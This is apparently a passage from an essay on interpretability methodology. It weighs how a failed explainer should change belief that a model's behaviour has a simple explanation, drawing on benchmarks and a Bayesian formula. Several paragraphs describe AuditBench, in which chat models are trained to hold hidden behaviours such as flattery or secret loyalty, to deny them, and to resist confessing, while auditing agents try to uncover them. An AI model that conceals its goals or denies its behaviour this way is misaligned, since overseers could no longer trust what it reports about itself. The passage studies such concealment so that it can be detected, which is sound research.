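A parity is also completely hidden from simple procedures only under special conditions, such as when each bit is on half the time. Most features of a text, such as a joke or a mention of football, are usually absent. Suppose each of the three secret bits is on only 10 percent of the time. Always answering no is then right 75.6 percent of the time. A rule that uses one of the secret bits is right 82 percent of the time, and the parity of two of them is right 90 percent of the time. Software that grows a decision tree one question at a time could find the full rule, because each question about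 a secret bit improves the predictions. Combinations of features in real data will often allow such partial improvements, but there may still be a rule when a simple procedure finds none.

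## How to tell a weak explainer from a behaviour that resists explanation

No general method can prove that a trained model's behaviour has no short description, so a researcher whose explainer has failed must rely on evidence rather than proof. Noise, too few examples, a weak explainer, missing terms and a behaviour with no short description can all produce the same low score. Five tests help to tell these causes apart, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort.

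### Measuring the noise

The easiest test is to run the model again on the same inputs. Two runs show how often the model repeats its answers, while a hundred also show whether the randomness affects every input a little or a few inputs a lot. If the model answers yes 50 times out of 100 on one input and 100 times out of 100 on another, no explainer can reliably predict single answers to the first, but a good explainer should always get the second right.

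The researcher can also ask the explainer to predict how often the model outputs "yes", instead of a single answer. With 100 runs per input, the standard error of that frequency is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so little noise remains in the target. If the explainer still does badly, noise is not the main reason, but the other four reasons remain possible. The test doesn't work for events that happen only once, such as a judge's decision about a defendant, so the noise ceiling for those is always an estimate.

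### Planting explanations

A failure to explain a behaviour means little unless the explainer usually succeeds when there is something to find. Researchers can check this by planting known rules, running the explainer with the same budget and scoring, and counting how many rules it recovers. The rules should range from easy to hard. With an easy rule, a classifier might accept any text about football. A harder rule might accept only football texts that aren't questions, and a still harder one might accept texts that are either about football or questions, but not both. Null controls, which contain no rule to find, show how often the explainer falsely appears to succeed.

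Suppose a researcher studies 1,000 behaviours, and half of them have a simple explanation. The explainer finds 90 percent of planted explanations and reports a false success 5 percent of the time. If it does as well on real explanations, it misses 50 of the 500 that exist and correctly finds nothing in 475 of the other 500 cases. After a failure, the chance that a simple explanation exists is therefore 50 / 525, or about 10 percent. If the explainer finds only 30 percent, it misses 350, and the chance is 350 / 825, or 42 percent. In general,

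chance after a failure = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance beforehand, s is the share of existing explanations that the explainer finds, and f is the rate of false success.

The weak explainer's failure hardly changes the chance that a simple explanation exists, which was 50 percent to begin with. Its successes are much more informative. It has 150 true successes and 25 false ones, so a success raises that chance to 86 percent, compared with 95 percent for the stronger explainer.

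The starting chance that a simple explanation exists matters as much as the explainer. Someone who starts out 90 percent sure that there is one should still give it a 49 percent chance after the stronger explainer fails, while someone who starts at 10 percent should end at about 1 percent. People disagree about the starting chance. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise to new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that research into networks' mechanisms is hopeless if it is false. They reason that a network can generalise only by exploiting regularities, which allow compression. But a compressed description can still be far too long for a person to understand.

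### FIND and its successors

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of this kind, built from more than 2,000 functions with known rules. Some functions do arithmetic, some rearrange the letters of a word, and others respond to a subject such as road transport or look up a fact such as a country's capital. Many have a complication, such as added noise or an exception for South American countries. A language model could try each function on inputs of its choice before describing it in words or code.

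The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. Its results depended on the scoring, since a description can be good enough to recognise a function but too vague to compute it. For functions on letters and words, the agent's code reproduced the outputs exactly in only 23 percent of cases. Its written descriptions of the same functions scored 82 percent on an easier test, in which another model used them to pick the right example out of three (guessing would score 33 percent).

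*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) grades its 96 hidden systems by difficulty. An easy cipher, for example, preserves letter frequencies, while a hard one mostly destroys them. OpenAI's o3 averaged over 70 percent on most of the easy systems and about 40 percent on most of the hard ones. Yin and colleagues found that all the models they tested were poor at planning which inputs to try.

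*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could explain the insides of networks rather than functions. It used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. Agents had to identify each network's task and assign each of the 163 relevant components one of five roles. The best agent identified 83 percent of the tasks, and the best score for roles was 79 percent. Since 72 components share one role, always guessing that role would score 44 percent, so the best score was 62 percent of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

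In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a full-sized chat model. They trained each version to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigating agent questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, which makes a false success more likely than with a single guess.

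The newest models still often fail to reproduce a black box exactly. *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could rebuild 18 computer circuits after observing only their inputs and outputs. The agents' designs passed every test in 15.7 percent of trials. The circuits have exact descriptions, but not simple ones, since they contain between 3,700 and 648,400 cells.

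The table applies the formula to five results from four of these benchmarks, assuming even odds beforehand and a false-success rate of 5 percent.

| Benchmark and explainer | Planted explanations found | Chance that one exists after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues, GPT-4 agent | 52% | 34% |
| Khan and colleagues, best agent, tasks | 83% | 15% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% | 40% |
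| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% | 31% |
| Gou and colleagues, all agents | 15.7% | 47% |

With most of these explainers, a failure leaves roughly a one in three chance or more that there was something to find.

### Why planted explanations may be easier to find

People can plant only rules they can state, but a real behaviour may depend on something nobody has a word for, which no positive control will include. The success rate on planted rules therefore probably overstates the success rate on real behaviours. If the explainer that finds 90 percent of planted explanations finds only 50 percent of real ones, it misses 250 of the 500, and the chance that a behaviour it fails to explain has a simple explanation rises from 10 to 34 percent.

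The way a behaviour is planted also affects how well a tool can explain it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. The best tool, which used a second model to write many opening passages for the target to continue, reached 86.6 percent on one group of models trained on documents. On the models trained on conversations, its advantage over ordinary chat was much smaller, and largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing. A model that has read a description of its own behaviour may just repeat it. Behaviours that arise by accident in training are probably more like the demonstrated ones.

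Khan and colleagues' networks are unusually tidy because their training, unlike ordinary training, penalised any contribution from components outside the planned circuit. The agents still did well on a naturally trained circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components. But other researchers had already published an analysis of that circuit, so the agents may have known some of the answers.

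Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, show that an explainer may recall an answer instead of finding it by experiment. Claude Opus 4.1 could, without running any experiments, list the components of a well-known circuit in GPT-2 and say what each one does. The researchers tested how much their agent relied on such knowledge by mixing random values into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once random values made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, so it wasn't working from memory alone. With less randomness, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still see the pattern or because it remembered the answer.

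Published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers described one component of a small model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention only 42 percent of the time. An agent would have lost marks for correctly rejecting the published description.

Planted rules can be made to resemble real data more closely. The benchmark in *Searching for What Matters* (2026) starts from public tables, keeps their variables and realistic ranges, and plants seven kinds of pattern. One is Simpson's reversal, in which a trend in the whole dataset reverses within each subgroup. Planted rules can also be harder to uncover than real ones, because a model may be trained to conceal them, while most real behaviours aren't deliberately concealed.

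### Strengthening the explainer until scores level off

If the explainer fails on the real behaviour and finds only some of the planted ones, the obvious response is to improve it by using a better model, collecting more examples or letting it choose its own inputs, until its score stops rising.

Scores on FIND were far from that point in 2023. Llama-2-70b successfully explained arithmetic functions 1 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 12 percent and GPT-4 33 percent. All these functions had short descriptions, so the low scores of Llama-2-70b and GPT-3.5 were not evidence that the behaviour was inexplicable.

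The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of model for functions that respond to a subject. When the models chose all their own test words, GPT-4 scored 56 percent and GPT-3.5 scored 39 percent. The agents tended to start with words such as "apple" and "dog," which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. Schwettmann and colleagues then gave them ten starting words, two of which were related to the subject. GPT-4 rose to 89 percent and GPT-3.5 to 88. Both models could recognise the subject but hadn't searched widely enough to find it.

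When the researcher can list every candidate rule, a stricter test is to compare the language model with Bayesian inference, which makes the best possible use of the evidence by weighing all the candidates by how well they fit it. If Bayesian inference identifies the rule and the language model doesn't, the examples were sufficient and the explainer was weak. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) made this comparison and found that language models did worse than Bayesian inference, even when they chose their own experiments. The experiments each model chose helped that model but were not much use to others.

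Adding tools doesn't always strengthen an explainer. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool meant to make the target more honest, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. Agents sometimes ignored useful tools or couldn't separate the evidence from the noise. In Khan and colleagues' study, only 52 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code worked, so some of its failures had more to do with programming than with the networks. Each added tool or other change meant to improve an explainer therefore needs its own test on planted explanations.

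Once the scores level off, a failure to explain is less likely to come from too few examples or a weak explainer. The scores for GPT-2 XL's neurons, for example, stayed low with better prompts and stronger explainers. But explainers trained on similar text may all miss the same thing, and a plateau among one year's models is weak evidence about the next year's. The needed terms may also be missing, or the behaviour may have no short description.

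### Changing the vocabulary

A stronger explainer doesn't help if the explanation can't use the right terms, so the researcher also has to change what the explanation can refer to. For example, the explanation might describe style as well as subject, or combinations of internal features as well as single ones.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a sparse autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta," such as "station" and "Stanford," but apparently not to "state." A second feature responded only to "state." Each had a reasonable description of its own, but the first feature's exception made sense only when an expert looked at the two together.

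Sometimes a new vocabulary makes little difference. Gou and colleagues gave their agents a second version of each circuit task that stated the circuit's purpose and the role of each pin. The average score rose only from 28.3 to 31.8 percent, and the share of perfect designs stayed at 15.7 percent. GPT-6 Astra's reward rose from 0.32 to 1.00 on one circuit, which equals the original design, but fell on several others. Each of these figures averages only three trials. Missing terms were probably not the main obstacle for most of the circuits.

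A larger vocabulary also gives an explainer more chances to fit the behaviour by luck, so the explainer should do better with it than with a random vocabulary of the same size, the kind of test used in the comparisons with frozen autoencoders. If many vocabularies fail, missing terms become a less likely cause, but they can't be ruled out because nobody can try every vocabulary.

The scoring method can also cause a failure. Researchers often test an explanation of one component by replacing the component with a simplified version and measuring how much the model's performance drops. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant says that the drop might come from a different algorithm or from clumsy replacement, since the rest of the network depends on the original component's exact numbers. Another replies that the explanation may simply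 be wrong. Retraining the rest of the network around the simplified version can help identify the cause. If performance recovers, the clumsy replacement probably caused the drop, although the retrained network might have learned to compensate for a bad explanation.

### Letting independent teams try

A research group tends to approach problems in the same way, so the last test is to let other groups try. The best-known attempt at this concerned people's lives rather than a model's outputs. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams had thousands of survey answers about each family, covering the child's birth to age nine.

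The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables. The organisers scored every team on families whose outcomes no team had seen. This matters with many teams, because 160 teams with a false-success rate of 5 percent would produce about eight false successes.

The result is strong evidence that the methods of the time could not predict these outcomes well from this survey. It doesn't show that the outcomes are unpredictable from other data, or even from the same questions put to many more families, since the teams could learn from the outcomes of only about 2,000 families. It is also weak evidence about whether the outcomes can be explained, because researchers can understand why poverty harms school results without being able to predict one child's grades.

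Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for the reasons (*The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, 2024). They divide the error into two parts. One part comes from what the survey answers leave out, such as events after the last interview, questions nobody asked and imprecise answers. No method could remove this part without better data. The other comes from learning imperfectly from a limited number of families. They conclude that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

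A black-box model suits this test better than a child's life does, because its input and internal numbers determine its output, apart from any deliberate randomness, and no later event can affect that output. If 160 teams all failed to predict such a model's output from its complete inputs, they couldn't blame missing data.

Extra teams add less evidence when they tend to miss the same explanations. Suppose two teams each find 70 percent of existing explanations and falsely report success in 5 percent of cases where none exists. If their errors are independent, both miss an existing explanation 9 percent of the time, and when both fail, the chance that an explanation exists is also 9 percent. If they always succeed and fail together, that chance stays at 24 percent, the same as after one team's failure.

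Using different approaches can make the errors more independent. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent noticed a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs when it only chatted with the model, but in 37 when it also had transcripts from an automated auditing program. For a planted tendency to defer to users, the transcripts raised the count from 17 to 41. The agent's overall success rate was slightly lower with the transcripts, so a researcher who therefore used only chat would have lost most of the gain in detecting deference.

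Kim and colleagues asked three experts, working separately, why language models had failed to describe many of an autoencoder's 16,384 features. The experts could attribute a failure to the language model, if it had missed a pattern in wording or context, or to the feature, if it responded to texts with nothing in common. Each expert attributed most failures to the feature, and among the failures they judged by hand, they did so 61 times out of 81.

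These judgments are only moderately reliable. The experts agreed with one another moderately to substantially, but the classifier that extended about 100 hand-made judgments from each expert to all the other features did much worse. "Nothing in common" also means that a person saw no pattern in about 20 short texts, so it is an explainer's failure too. One expert at first rejected the description "missing" for a feature, then looked again and found the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted."

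### Two standards from 2026

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a claim about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible across runs, and able to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They judge four families of methods, and none clearly meets all three conditions. They rate simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers as reproducible, but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and maps of a model's attention fail all three conditions.

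Their main example is a translation model trained on texts in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that leads the model to choose masculine words could represent either idea. The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor," but may not be if it represents "male." Both readings fit all the training data, so telling them apart requires a new kind of sentence, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

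A failed search can support only a specific claim, such as "No rule based on these 20 topics predicts more than 82 percent of the model's answers." Another researcher could refute that claim by finding a rule that does. Searching can't refute the general claim that the model has a simple explanation, because the next attempt might succeed.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting a human choice, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining what produced it. Suppose a language model predicts which gambles people accept and says that they fear losses. A much weaker system could do as well by predicting the choice and then adding a reason from a psychology textbook. The model should be credited with an explanation only if the evidence rules out such alternatives. One test is to describe the same gamble as a gain and then as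 a loss, which should change people's choices if fear of losses is the cause. Another test, a positive control, is to check whether the model can recover the known motives of simulated people.

Wang considers the objection that accurate prediction plus a plausible reason is enough. That may be true in fields where the aim is to help a user understand or challenge a decision. But Wang seems right to demand more for a claim about causes, because a system that has no information about the cause can still predict accurately and give a plausible reason.

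### When the demand for a baseline comes too early

Requiring every method to beat a simple baseline could end useful work too early. New methods usually perform worse than old ones at first, and exploratory research may not yet have a task on which to compare them. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* accepts this and compares support for such work to "industrial policy," in which a government subsidises an industry that can't yet compete. The participant still wants the work to be compared with other methods eventually.

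Wang's distinctions suggest how to handle the period in between. We can credit a language model with proposing a mechanism worth testing even without a baseline, but a claim that the mechanism is the explanation requires one.

The final comparison may have to be very demanding. By a rough estimate in the dialogue, an explanation that preserves less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance, measured against a very crude text predictor, would reduce it to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The missing 2 percent could therefore include everything that made GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5. Another participant doubts that explanations need to reach 99 percent to be useful, since much of the difference that matters for safety may lie in a few places that researchers could study directly.

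If nobody has measured how often a new exploratory method finds planted explanations, we have no value of s to put into the formula. The method's failure to explain a model's behaviour is then no reason to think that the behaviour resists explanation.
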